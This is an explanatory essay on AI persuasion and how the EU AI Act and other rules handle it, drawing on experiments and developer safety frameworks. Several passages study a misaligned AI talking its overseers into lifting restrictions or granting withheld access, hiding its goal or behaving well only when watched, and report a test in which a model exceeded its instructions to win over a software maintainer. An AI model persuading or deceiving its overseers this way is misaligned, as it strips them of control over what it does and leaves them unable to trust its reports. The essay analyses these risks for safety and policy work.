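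"Superhuman persuasion" can mean that an AI system beats the best human persuaders under the same conditions. Chatbots did this in 2026, when they out-argued champion debaters and professional fundraisers by text. The term can also mean that an AI system can get almost anyone to do almost anything. No experiment has come close to that, since about half of the people who opposed a position still didn't support it after talking to the AI.

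### Talking the overseers round

Tadepalli writes that an AI system could convince people to act on its behalf before it can act in the world on its own. The worry mainly concerns misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) urged researchers working on this problem to study influence over people, calling it a present risk rather than a future one. Gausen works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

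Several things have to happen before a misaligned system can do serious damage this way:

1. The system has a goal that its overseers would reject, and one of them stands in its way. This might be an auditor who decides whether a model is safe to release, an engineer who can give it access to other computers, or a manager who can shut it down.
2. The system can put its case to that person, either directly or through the reports, code and test results it produces.
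3. The person can't check the case independently, or doesn't.
4. The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
5. Nobody reverses the decision in time.

The obstacles that hold back a political campaign matter much less when an AI system tries to persuade its overseers. Overseers engage with the system by default, it may need to persuade only one of them, and a change of opinion that fades within a month can still affect a decision made in a minute.

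Overseers have the advantage of being on their guard. General warnings roughly halved the opinion change in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, and an auditor starts out more suspicious than a survey participant. But a system that works with people all day gets many chances to persuade them. If it has a 5% chance of winning over a given overseer on each of 50 occasions, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If two people must approve each request and they judge it independently, the chance per occasion falls to 0.25% and the total to about 12%. Both totals assume that failed attempts raise no alarm, and they would be lower if some did. The second total would be higher if the same convincing report tended to mislead both reviewers.

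This fear relies on much the same mechanism as the political experiments, in which a model offers plausible claims faster than anyone can check them, and on people's habit of deferring to a system that is usually right. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, an experiment at Anthropic, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured that deference in 50 professional analysts, who studied data on a policy and recommended whether to roll it out or discontinue it. The analysts worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026).

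The analysts had two defensible options at four points in the analysis and again at the final recommendation. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know the agent had been assigned a side.

A coin flip set which way the agent leaned on the four analytical decisions. Analysts went with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it, so reversing the coin flip would have changed about 72 choices in every 100. The agent's lean also made analysts 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. Its leans on those four decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent may therefore be able to determine a conclusion without arguing for it, by influencing the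 smaller choices that lead to it.

Most of the analysts didn't seem to notice how much they had deferred. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Deferring to the agent was not a mistake in this experiment, because both options were defensible and deferring saved effort. An auditor who knows that a wrong answer could be catastrophic has more reason to resist. The closest thing to a bad decision in the experiment was recommending a policy that conflicted with the analyst's own estimate of its effects. The agent's lean raised the rate of such recommendations by 23 percentage points, but a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in nine. Herdagdelen and colleagues still worry that the leanings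 of AI systems will settle important decisions, including in research meant to keep AI safe.

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), AISI's review of two years of its research, reports that a model exceeded its instructions during a test in summer 2026 and tried to win over the human maintainer of a software project.

### Influence for whoever controls the best model

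A model that obeys its owner perfectly raises a different worry, because it will argue for whatever the owner wants. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government warned that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". The warning is about AI in general, and persuasion is only one way AI could do this.

For that to happen, a company or government would need either a much more persuasive model than anyone else has or control of an assistant that much of the population already uses. It would have to be willing to use the model for its own ends, and its staff would have to cooperate or fail to notice. Its rivals, the press and competing chatbots would also have to fail to correct what people had come to believe.

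A lead in persuasiveness alone may not last, since a competitor wouldn't necessarily need the largest model to catch up. A reward model made a small open model as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A lead in users is harder to copy. The owner of a popular assistant could influence people through what the assistant favours, plays down or leaves out, which is closer to how the bookselling chatbots worked than to a debate. Tadepalli's search for AI persuasion in the real world found little, but it deliberately excluded AI systems that control what a platform recommends.

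The experiments found very different effects from hidden steering. In Kalla's field experiment, eight weeks of it moved political opinions by about one point, whereas the coding agent's lean changed most of the analysts' choices. In both cases, people didn't know the system was steering them. But Kalla's participants already had a view on the policy and mostly used their chatbot for other things, while the analysts were using the agent for the task it was steering, and the choices were close calls. This suggests that the owner of a popular agent could have more power over technical decisions that few people care about, such as how to measure whether a policy works, than over votes. The researchers set the agent's leans by coin flip, but a company could choose them, or create them in training without meaning to.

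### Campaigns and fraud with unlimited advocates

Simon writes that people worry politicians could use AI to steer votes, scammers could use it to take people's money, and chatbots could talk people into joining a cult or endangering their health. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* attributes the main risk more to the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content than to the persuasiveness of any single message.

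Some of this is already happening. AISI cites reports of state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies, of extremists who used it to expand recruitment, and of influence operations that produced content quickly in many languages. AISI notes that these cases don't show how effective the influence was. Tadepalli describes hundreds of fake accounts, uncovered by the Midas Project, that argued for letting Nvidia sell its chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

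A persuader of this kind needs a capable model with weak or missing safeguards, a way to reach people, targets who reply, and a result before those targets reconsider. The model is the easiest of these to get. Low reply rates severely limit political campaigns but limit fraud much less. On the assumptions made earlier, a million messages would lead to 10,000 conversations and gain a campaign about 670 lasting supporters. If a fraudster takes $5,000 from one in every hundred people who reply, the same 10,000 conversations yield $500,000 and, at five cents each, cost $500 to run.

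Political persuasion and fraud also work differently. Political persuasion mostly uses factual claims, some of them false, and people can hear the other side later. Fraud depends on trust in a false identity, and one mistake by the victim is enough for it to succeed. The donation experiment shows that AI can get people to give small sums to a real charity, but it can't show how many would give their savings to a stranger.

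### How developers treat the risk

In September 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a "critical capability level" for manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version, in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and if this can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

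If a model reaches the level, Google has to develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model outside the company. In judging that risk, Google can consider whether other companies' public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. It could therefore find it easier to justify releasing a highly manipulative model once others had done so.

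Google calls its manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends protecting models at this level from theft as strongly as models at its chemical, biological and cyberattack levels, but less strongly than models that could automate AI research. Google argues that harm from manipulation would unfold more slowly and that society can defend itself.

Google classifies manipulation as misuse by outsiders, which fits the fear of mass campaigns and fraud better than the other two fears. It doesn't require its precautions against manipulation for internal use, where a misaligned model would interact with many of its overseers. A separate level for models that can get around basic oversight does cover internal use. Persuading an overseer would arguably count as getting around oversight, although Google doesn't mention persuasion there. Google considers background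 checks and access restrictions sufficient for now against misuse by insiders. These controls can stop a rogue employee, but they do little to prevent misuse by the people who decide what the model is for.

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking dangerous abilities, had four categories: persuasion, cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It graded each risk from low to critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a revision on 15 April that focused more sharply on specific severe harms and dropped persuasion as a tracked category.

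OpenAI's reason, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of its challenges needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work on standards and state laws for recording the origin of AI-generated content. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

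Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that OpenAI was considering only mundane and reversible harms, and that the threat would not stay limited to those. A highly persuasive AI system might also persuade other AI systems. That would matter if companies rely on one model to supervise another, because the supervising model might be no harder to persuade than a person. Provenance labels would help against a faked video, but they would not protect an engineer from being persuaded by a report that the engineer already knows an AI wrote.

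OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and EU rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and mentions influence operations and election interference. It sets three tiers of increasing danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI doesn't yet estimate how likely or severe the harm from manipulation would be, because it considers its approach to be at an early stage. The company argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

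Monitoring after release is a reasonable way to handle influence operations, because their success depends largely on how many people they reach, which a test before release can't measure. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, so it would miss a campaign that runs an open model on its own computers. Monitoring after release also comes too late if a model has already persuaded the people who decide whether to release it. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control cover models that deceive people or evade detection, but their examples don't include a model that persuades its overseers through open argument.

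Besides the experiment with analysts, Anthropic has studied how often its assistant distorts users' beliefs, value judgements or actions in real use. It calls such conversations disempowering and says that the assistant's influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases. This research concerns harm that can happen without anyone intending it, whereas the Google and OpenAI policies on manipulation concentrate on deliberate misuse.

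The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites ethical limits on manipulation research, which help explain why these policies remain tentative. A company can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack by letting it attack a simulated network, but there is no equally good simulation of a person.

### Long relationships, experts and people in charge

AISI's Human Influence team has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. But most published experiments on AI persuasion last only minutes, and the participants are members of the public with little at stake.

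Over months, an AI could persuade someone through trust and attachment, which a single conversation hardly has time to build. Gausen reported that in AISI's longer studies people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and that moderately relationship-seeking systems created the strongest attachment. Gausen also suggested that training models to satisfy people's short-term preferences may favour features that create attachment. In the 21-day companion trial, however, word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. Neither result shows whether a trusted companion could talk someone into a harmful decision. Even without romance, an engineer who has worked with the same AI agent every day for a year might be in a similar position if the agent has nearly always been right.

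Studies have mostly had experts compete against the AI, rather than testing whether it could persuade them. Nobody measured how easily a chatbot could persuade the champion debaters, for example. Anthropic's 50 analysts are the main exception, but the choices they faced had no right answer. A harder test would have the agent argue for the wrong answer to a question that experts could get right with effort.

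None of the participants in the published experiments had the authority to release an AI model, shut one down or give it new permissions. Researchers could approximate that situation by hiding known flaws in the evidence about a model and asking experienced auditors to decide whether it is safe to release while an AI system argues for approval. They could then compare auditors who work alone with auditors who must agree with a colleague, which would also show whether two reviewers make independent mistakes.

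## Does the ban reach these kinds of persuasion?

Someone who thinks the AI Act leaves people exposed to persuasive chatbots could argue as follows:

1. The ban reaches only influence that escapes people's awareness, manipulates them or deceives them.
2. Language models persuade mainly through claims that people read consciously.
3. The harms that AI safety researchers fear would come about through claims of that kind.
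4. So the ban misses those harms.

The conclusion follows only if a claim that someone reads consciously can't manipulate or deceive them. An invented statistic is a counterexample, since people have to read it to be deceived by it. The argument is stronger for accurate claims, and lawyers disagree about whether the ban can cover those.

### Can accurate claims manipulate people?

An AI system breaks the ban only if it uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. But the final text covers much more than flashed images, including techniques that people notice but can't resist. A system that uses such a technique can break the ban because of its effect on people, even if nobody intended that effect.

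The law scholars Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that the ban still overlooks the way language models usually mislead people. They are concerned with answers that are correct, or can't be proven wrong, but steer people through flattery, selective framing or recommendations that look like neutral information. On their reading, Article 5(1)(a) covers only manipulation that is intentional, subliminal and appreciably harmful, and the word "purposefully" requires proof of a manipulative purpose, which is absent when a model has drifted into flattering its users.

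The European Commission reads the article differently. It says the objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, the deployer or the AI system itself, because the Act's definition of an AI system allows for implicit objectives that nobody programmed. The Future of Privacy Forum also concludes that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate. The article also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, so a technique doesn't have to be subliminal for the ban to apply. Li and colleagues may still be right about what will happen in practice, because a company whose chatbot flatters people would probably try to rely on the exemption for incidental manipulation.

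Accuracy is not a complete defence either. The Commission cites a 2013 judgment in which the Court of Justice held, under EU consumer law, that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. That might apply to the chatbots that sold books by describing the alternatives in a few flat words.

Consumer law also suggests that authorities should normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group that the system targets. That law treats the average person as reasonably well informed, observant and careful, but the Court ruled in 2024 that cognitive biases may still impair such a person's decisions. The Commission adds that where manipulation is highly personalised, authorities can instead examine its effect on particular individuals. This could become the usual approach for chatbots, because they write something different for each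 user.

Of the ban's terms, "subliminal" fits chatbots least. Krook points out that people are aware of what they read in an ordinary text conversation. A chatbot could perhaps prime users, for example by returning to certain ideas until the users feel more favourable towards a product. But Krook expects a court to demand a lot of proof, since researchers doubt that such priming works. An authority could more easily argue that the technique is manipulative.

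Applying the ban would still require telling manipulation from argument, and there is little to help anyone do so consistently. Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, looked for a dataset of messages that people had labelled as rational persuasion or manipulation, which a computer could learn from, and found none.

### Does reading a claim protect the reader?

The finding that language models persuade mainly with facts holds best for opinions about policy. Information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for collecting signatures, and the bookselling chatbots relied mostly on leaving information out. The ban concerns decisions, which is where the evidence for conscious, fact-based persuasion is weakest.

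Even when an AI persuades people with facts, presenting too many might impair their ability to make an informed decision. If checking a claim takes two minutes, checking all 37 claims in a typical conversation with the 2026 debating systems would take 74 minutes, about five times as long as the conversation. Someone who decides at the end of the conversation will have checked few or none. The European Commission says that manipulative techniques can exploit "situational factors" as well as biases and vulnerabilities. An operator who relied on users having no time to check claims would arguably be exploiting such a factor.

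But this argument could cover far too much. Newspapers and lawyers also make more claims than most people can verify, and chatbot users don't have to make up their minds before they close the window. Volume also doesn't explain all of the effect, since both the slowed AI and the chatbot told to be brief remained persuasive.

The argument seems strongest when people have to act during the conversation, such as when a chatbot asks for a donation or payment. It is much weaker for a vote several weeks later, when people have had time to check the claims and hear the other side.

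### Would the feared harms come through argument?

Safety researchers fear fraud, hidden influence by whoever owns a popular model, and AI systems that talk their overseers into bad decisions. The first two don't require persuasive, well-sourced arguments. Fraud depends mainly on false identities, and the Commission gives impersonating a friend or relative as an example of deception. The owner of a popular assistant could influence people by playing down some options, as the bookselling chatbots did.

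The overseer is the person most likely to face persuasion by a misaligned AI system. The system would probably have to conceal its goal, because an overseer who knew the goal would refuse to cooperate. Its claims might all be accurate even if its apparent reason for making them is false. Nobody has tested whether this kind of concealment would work on a person with real authority over an AI system.

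The argument that the ban misses the feared harms is therefore weaker than it looks, but the ban may still not reach them. A practice has to meet every condition to be banned, and the requirements of material distortion and significant harm exclude much that would count as manipulation.

### Seven cases

As of May 2026, authorities had no practical experience with the bans, so the table's answers are predictions based on the article and the Commission's guidelines.

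| Case | Prohibited technique? | Decision materially distorted? | Significant harm likely? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot that announces its purpose and makes accurate claims | No | No | No | No |
| The same chatbot hiding its purpose | Arguable | Arguable | Rarely | Probably not |
| The same chatbot with a quarter of its claims false | Yes, if the errors favour its side | Plausible | Depends on the subject | Rarely on policy, possibly on health |
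| Shopping assistant that steers people to sponsored goods | Probably | Probably | Only for costly or dangerous goods | Not for books, possibly for loans |
| Weeks of hidden argument about policy | Probably | Doubtful | Hard to show | Probably not |
| Companion chatbot that uses guilt | Yes | If the user becomes dependent | For some users | Possibly |
| Developer's internal system that argues its supervisors into lifting a restriction | Only if it misleads them | Yes, if it succeeds by misleading | Possibly very great | Unsettled |

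The announced campaign chatbot is clearly lawful because it tells people what it is trying to do and gives them accurate information to evaluate, which is how the Commission describes lawful persuasion. It stays lawful even if it is very good at changing minds.

### A campaign chatbot that hides its purpose or gets its facts wrong

A campaign chatbot that hides its purpose doesn't fit the European Commission's description of lawful persuasion, but that alone doesn't mean it uses a prohibited technique. A chatbot that falsely claims to be neutral is deceiving people. One that never mentions its purpose is harder to classify, but it may fit better under manipulation, which the Commission says usually involves covert techniques that lead people to decisions they might not have made if they had known about the influence.

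The British disclosure experiment offers some evidence of this. Opinions moved about half as far when people could read the chatbot's instructions. Many of the participants who weren't shown the instructions would therefore probably have ended up with different opinions if they had seen them. An authority would still have to show that these participants' ability to make an informed decision was appreciably impaired, and that they then made a decision.

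The harm requirement is the biggest obstacle to applying the ban. Someone persuaded to support a different housing policy has suffered no physical, psychological or financial damage. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly notes that automated profiling for political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm.

The Commission says that the main kinds of harm may combine with "broader societal harms" and notes that the Act aims to protect democracy, but it also says that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. On that reading, damage to an election would not be enough if no individual voter had suffered. A court could disagree, because the article covers harm to a "group of persons" and the Commission's guidelines do not bind courts.

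False claims make the deception easier to prove but do not increase the harm. If a quarter of the chatbot's 37 claims were false, a user would read about nine false claims. If most of those errors favored the campaign, the provider would struggle to blame hallucination.

But nine false claims about housing policy would still be unlikely to cause significant harm, while nine about a vaccine could put someone in hospital. So the same technique with the same error rate could be lawful on one subject and prohibited on another.

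### Sponsored goods and slanted answers

The evidence of distorted decisions is strongest for the shopping assistant, because the persuasive chatbots in the bookshop experiment changed what nearly four in ten customers chose.

The technique also resembles one of the European Commission's examples of manipulation, in which a system secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. In both cases, the seller benefits from a method that customers can't see. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about sponsored answers that use accurate content "as a disguise for influence".

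But a poor choice of e-book does little harm. The ban becomes relevant when an assistant uses the same methods to sell loans, pensions or medical products. The Commission's example is a chatbot that advertises to people using flashed images, inaudible sounds or their emotional dependency, and pushes them into significantly harmful financial decisions. An assistant that used bland descriptions and omissions instead would still have to cause a comparable loss for the ban to apply.

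By contrast, making hidden arguments about policy over several weeks is a covert technique by design, but its effect in the eight-week experiment was probably too small to count as material distortion.

An authority could rely on the operator's objective instead of the effect, since the article covers both. A company that secretly sets out to change its users' votes arguably has the objective of distorting their behaviour, even if it fails. But the article also requires that significant harm be reasonably likely, and a method that barely works is unlikely to cause it, so the ban would probably not apply.

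The rule that harms can accumulate fits the cases that worry Krook, in which seemingly insignificant conversations worsen one person's mental health over weeks or months. It fits much less well when a chatbot shifts many people's opinions slightly, because no individual suffers much.

### A companion that uses guilt

A companion chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for leaving exploits an emotional vulnerability, which the Commission regards as typical of manipulation. Loneliness isn't among the vulnerabilities listed in Article 5(1)(b), but the Commission says Article 5(1)(a) may cover manipulation that exploits other weaknesses.

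One needy reply is probably too little to fall under the ban, since it kept people in the chat for only about half a minute longer. According to the Commission, the ban could cover a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour that could lead to suicide or violence. It doesn't cover an app that imitates a person and keeps users engaged but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. An app that pleads with users every night for a year could fall into either category, and the experiments were too short to show which.

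Krook discusses the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow held the chatbot responsible. Krook thinks the ban could apply to such a system on one reading, but proving it would be exceptionally hard. The man was already in great distress, so a court could not easily attribute his death to the chatbot. A company that makes money from users' attention also gains nothing from losing a user.

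Krook relied partly on the European Parliament's draft of the recital, and the Commission's later guidelines make the test look easier to meet. In one of their examples, a well-being chatbot encourages some users to exercise excessively without resting or drinking water, which could give one of them a heart attack. The ban applies even if the provider never intended this, because it could have expected some people to follow the advice and took no suitable precautions.

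Causation would remain a problem in a case like Eliza's. The Commission does not hold providers responsible for harm from events in a user's personal life that the providers couldn't foresee. It also notes that an AI system's opacity may affect whether an authority can establish a causal link.

Labeling the companion as a machine wouldn't necessarily protect users. Krook argues that people can know this and still become attached, much as an audience enjoys a magic trick that it knows is a trick. Krook also cites a study funded by Meta in which people were more likely to trust an application after learning that it used AI.

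### A developer's own system

Suppose an AI company uses its newest model to write code and run experiments, and the model persuades its supervisors to give it internet access they had deliberately withheld. The first question is whether the AI Act applies inside the company at all. If it does, the next question is whether the model manipulated the supervisors.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls this an open question. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The exemption for research and testing before release would cover a company whose testers ask a model to argue for internet access to see how persuasive it is. But companies also use unreleased models for ordinary work. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

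The strongest argument for covering such use is that the definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The European Commission gives the example of a public authority that builds and then uses a system to predict benefit fraud. On this view, the exclusion for development ends when employees start relying on the system, even if the company never sells it. The ban applies to AI systems rather than bare models, but a model that can run experiments and ask for permissions has the tools and interface that make it part of a system.

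A second exclusion covers systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly and compares it with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale scientific research under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. On this reading, the exclusion would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to behave deceptively so that they can study it, but not a general-purpose model that helps to build its successor.

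Pistillo acknowledges some problems with this comparison. Some science is done on a large scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and under EU data protection law scientific research is a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded work. A company could argue that its whole research programme deserves the same treatment.

Geography may matter even more, because the leading developers have their headquarters outside the EU. If the system, its supervisors and everything it produces stay in California, the Act probably doesn't apply. It might apply if the company also let staff in Paris use the system, or sent them its research results. Pistillo says it is still unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

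If the Act does apply, much depends on how the system persuaded its supervisors. Its conduct would resemble the Commission's example of a system that detects evaluations if it hid a goal, left out unfavorable test results, or behaved well only while its supervisors were watching. The supervisors would then have lifted a restriction they would otherwise have kept. The article also covers harm to third parties, so harm from a later cyberattack could count even if the victims had never spoken to the system. An authority would have to show that such harm was reasonably likely, perhaps based on the access the supervisors had granted.

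In contrast, an honest system that made an accurate but one-sided case would probably break no rule, even if the decision proved catastrophic. In Anthropic's experiment, analysts usually went along with an agent that argued this way. This kind of persuasion best supports the argument that the ban misses the feared harms.

Enforcement would also be awkward because the company would be both the provider and the deployer, and the people deceived would be its own employees. Under the Commission's guidelines, employees acting under the company's control don't count as deployers. Any fine would therefore fall on the company, probably after the harm had happened, and an authority might never hear about the case unless someone inside reported it. The threat of a fine gives a company a reason to take precautions, but a supervisor could still agree to what the system asks.

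### The case for leaving ordinary argument alone

A court could close some of these gaps by reading the ban more broadly, for instance by treating the use of many accurate claims at once as manipulation, but there are good reasons not to.

One is freedom of expression. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as to express opinions. The European Commission lists this among the rights that the Act's prohibitions aim to uphold, and says that authorities must interpret the Act in the light of the Charter. A chatbot may have no right to speak, but the campaign that runs it does, and people have a right to hear the chatbot's arguments. A ban would, for example, punish a prisoners' charity for running a chatbot that openly argued for shorter sentences and changed many minds with accurate evidence.

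Another is respect for people's judgement. Shielding adults from true statements because those statements might convince them treats them as incapable of weighing reasons. It also implies that someone else knows which changes of mind are genuine, and in politics that would be a public authority with its own interests. Many people who give up a conspiracy theory after talking to a chatbot end up with more accurate beliefs, and the chatbot's skill is no reason to see them as victims.

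A broad ban might also make chatbots less useful. Companies that risk losing up to 7% of their worldwide turnover could decide that their assistants shouldn't discuss elections, immigration or drug policy. Li and colleagues share some of this concern, even though they think current law does too little about manipulation. They warn that people may see too much state interference with AI answers as attempted censorship. They also argue that rules focused on accuracy could lead companies to prefer "safer" answers that leave out minority views and avoid challenging widely accepted ones.

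But deregulating AI companies wouldn't make public debate free, because, as Li and colleagues point out, it would leave the infrastructure of that debate under private control. If a popular assistant quietly favours its owner's side, its users receive a narrower range of information than they think, and no rival can reply in the same chat window. People who use a campaign's chatbot, by contrast, know that the campaign has opponents and can look for them.

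The appeal to people's judgement also depends on their having the information they need. People weighing advice normally want to know whether the adviser has an interest in the outcome. Disclosing that interest doesn't restrict what the chatbot may say, and in the British experiment the chatbot still changed opinions after people had read its instructions. An operator who hides the chatbot's purpose to get a larger effect can hardly claim to respect people's judgement.

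False claims are harder cases because someone has to decide what is false, and many political claims are disputed or depend on definitions. This is a reason to be cautious about penalising individual errors, but it is a much weaker defence for a company that trains a model to invent statistics, since an authority could examine the company's conduct without ruling on the policy question.

Selective but accurate argument is the most difficult case. All advocates leave things out, and a defence lawyer who volunteered evidence against the client would be doing a bad job. This misleads nobody in the courtroom, because everyone knows whose side the lawyer is on and another lawyer will speak for the other side. The same selection by a shopping assistant or a research agent misleads people who believe it is neutral. It would be reasonable to protect selective argument by advocates, but not by a system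 that passes itself off as an impartial adviser.

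## Rules aimed at purpose, falsehood, harm and capability

Article 5 applies only when a prohibited technique, a distorted decision and significant harm are all present. Other laws require less proof because each targets one feature of an AI system, such as who is speaking, who is paying, or what the underlying model can do. None of the rules in this table requires an authority to show that anyone has suffered significant harm.

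| Feature | Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | AI Act, Article 50 | Providers, and in some cases deployers | A system talks directly with people, or publishes certain texts |
| Purpose and sponsor | Regulation (EU) 2024/900 | Those who pay for and publish political advertising | Someone runs a political advertisement |
| Purpose | AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers | The maker intends the system to influence votes |
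| Falsehood | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses dealing with consumers | A sales practice is likely to change a purchase |
| Design | Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | An interface deceives or manipulates users |
| Harm | Texas's 2025 AI law | Developers and deployers | A system intentionally encourages self-harm, violence or crime |
| Dependence | China's rules on human-like AI services | Providers of such services | A system imitates a person and engages users emotionally |
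| Capability | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers who sign it | A model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk |

### The speaker

Two duties in Article 50 matter for persuasive text. Providers must design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest.

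The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough to tell people they are dealing with an AI. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The Commission expects reminders where people are easily misled or may become attached, as with financial advice or AI companions. Providers may omit the notice only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that the system is an AI.

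The duty probably does little to reduce persuasion in an ordinary chat window. Nearly everyone in the British disclosure experiment recognised the chatbot without a label, and adding one changed nothing. The duty should matter more on social media, where the Commission says it covers AI bots, because a label would have undermined the invented life stories on ChangeMyView.

But the researchers behind those comments might not have had to label anything, because the AI Act's research exemption also applies to Article 50. The Commission gives the example of a study that tests whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human. Research ethics rules would still apply. A campaign that ran the same accounts would not be exempt.

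A campaign could also avoid the notice by having volunteers properly review AI-drafted replies and send them as the voter's main contact, because the voter then isn't interacting directly with the AI. Reviewing takes time, so the campaign would lose some of the speed that seems to give AI systems their advantage over human debaters.

The duty to label published text has a similar exception. Deployers can leave out the label if a knowledgeable person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission requires the reviewer to at least check the facts, so the exception gives deployers a reason to be accurate. This incentive doesn't help people in private conversations, because a chatbot's answer to one user doesn't count as published.

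The European Commission's guidelines say that AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. This is the closest Article 50 comes to revealing a sponsor, but the guidelines are non-binding, and the article itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The disclosure might also omit the sponsor who matters. For example, a shopping agent could truthfully say that it works for a bookshop without mentioning that publishers pay the shop to promote certain titles.

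Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is less than half the maximum under Article 5.

### The purpose and the sponsor

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to the European Commission, political advertisements must carry a clear label and show who paid for them and what they cost. An advertiser that used personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria.

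Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but they think its reasoning would suit chatbots better than a label that only identifies the speaker as a machine. At present, a campaign that advertised its chatbot would presumably have to label the advertisement and name the sponsor, but it wouldn't have to do either in the conversation itself.

Simply extending the regulation to chatbots might not achieve much. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment remained persuasive even though all the participants had read that a campaign was behind it. Its effect fell only when people could also read its instructions, which the regulation doesn't require advertisers to publish. The rules on targeting would matter even less, since personalisation barely helps chatbots persuade.

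The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. Companies may sell or use high-risk systems only if they meet a set of requirements. The election category leaves out tools whose output voters never see, such as software for organising campaign staff.

In May 2026, the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the draft classifies a chatbot as high-risk if it is built for political actors to persuade voters to support a candidate or policy. This applies whether or not the chatbot succeeds, and whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group runs it. The requirements for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

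General-purpose assistants stay outside the category if they have sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice or offering only neutral information about elections. The European Partnership for Democracy reads the draft as covering assistants without such safeguards, but finds the point unclear and wants the Commission to make it explicit. On that reading, an assistant that recommended a candidate to a European voter, as Claude did to the voter in Los Angeles, might count as high-risk.

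The high-risk category does not require proof of a distorted decision or significant harm, the two conditions that make Article 5 so hard to apply to politics. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy. The logs could give an authority much of the evidence it would otherwise lack.

However, the requirements don't limit how persuasive a chatbot may be or oblige a campaign to show voters the chatbot's instructions. The category also concerns elections and referendums, so a chatbot that argued about housing policy two years before a vote could fall outside it. An assistant that quietly slanted its answers on the economy could also fall outside it, unless someone could show that its owner intended to influence votes.

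### False claims and manipulative design

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU consumer law that the Commission uses to interpret "distortion", is much easier to apply to a shopping assistant than Article 5. It prohibits misleading statements and omissions about a product. Hiding the commercial intent of a sales practice can also count as a misleading omission if that intent isn't apparent from the context. A misleading practice is unlawful if it is likely to affect what people buy, however small the loss. The bookselling chatbots that concealed their sponsorship would probably have broken this law, although the harm was too small for Article 5.

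The directive is less useful against a shop that labels its sponsored products, because most customers still chose a sponsored book despite the labels. An authority would have to argue that describing the other books in a few flat words was itself misleading. The Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead, which gives the argument some support, but the authority would have to compare many conversations to show the pattern.

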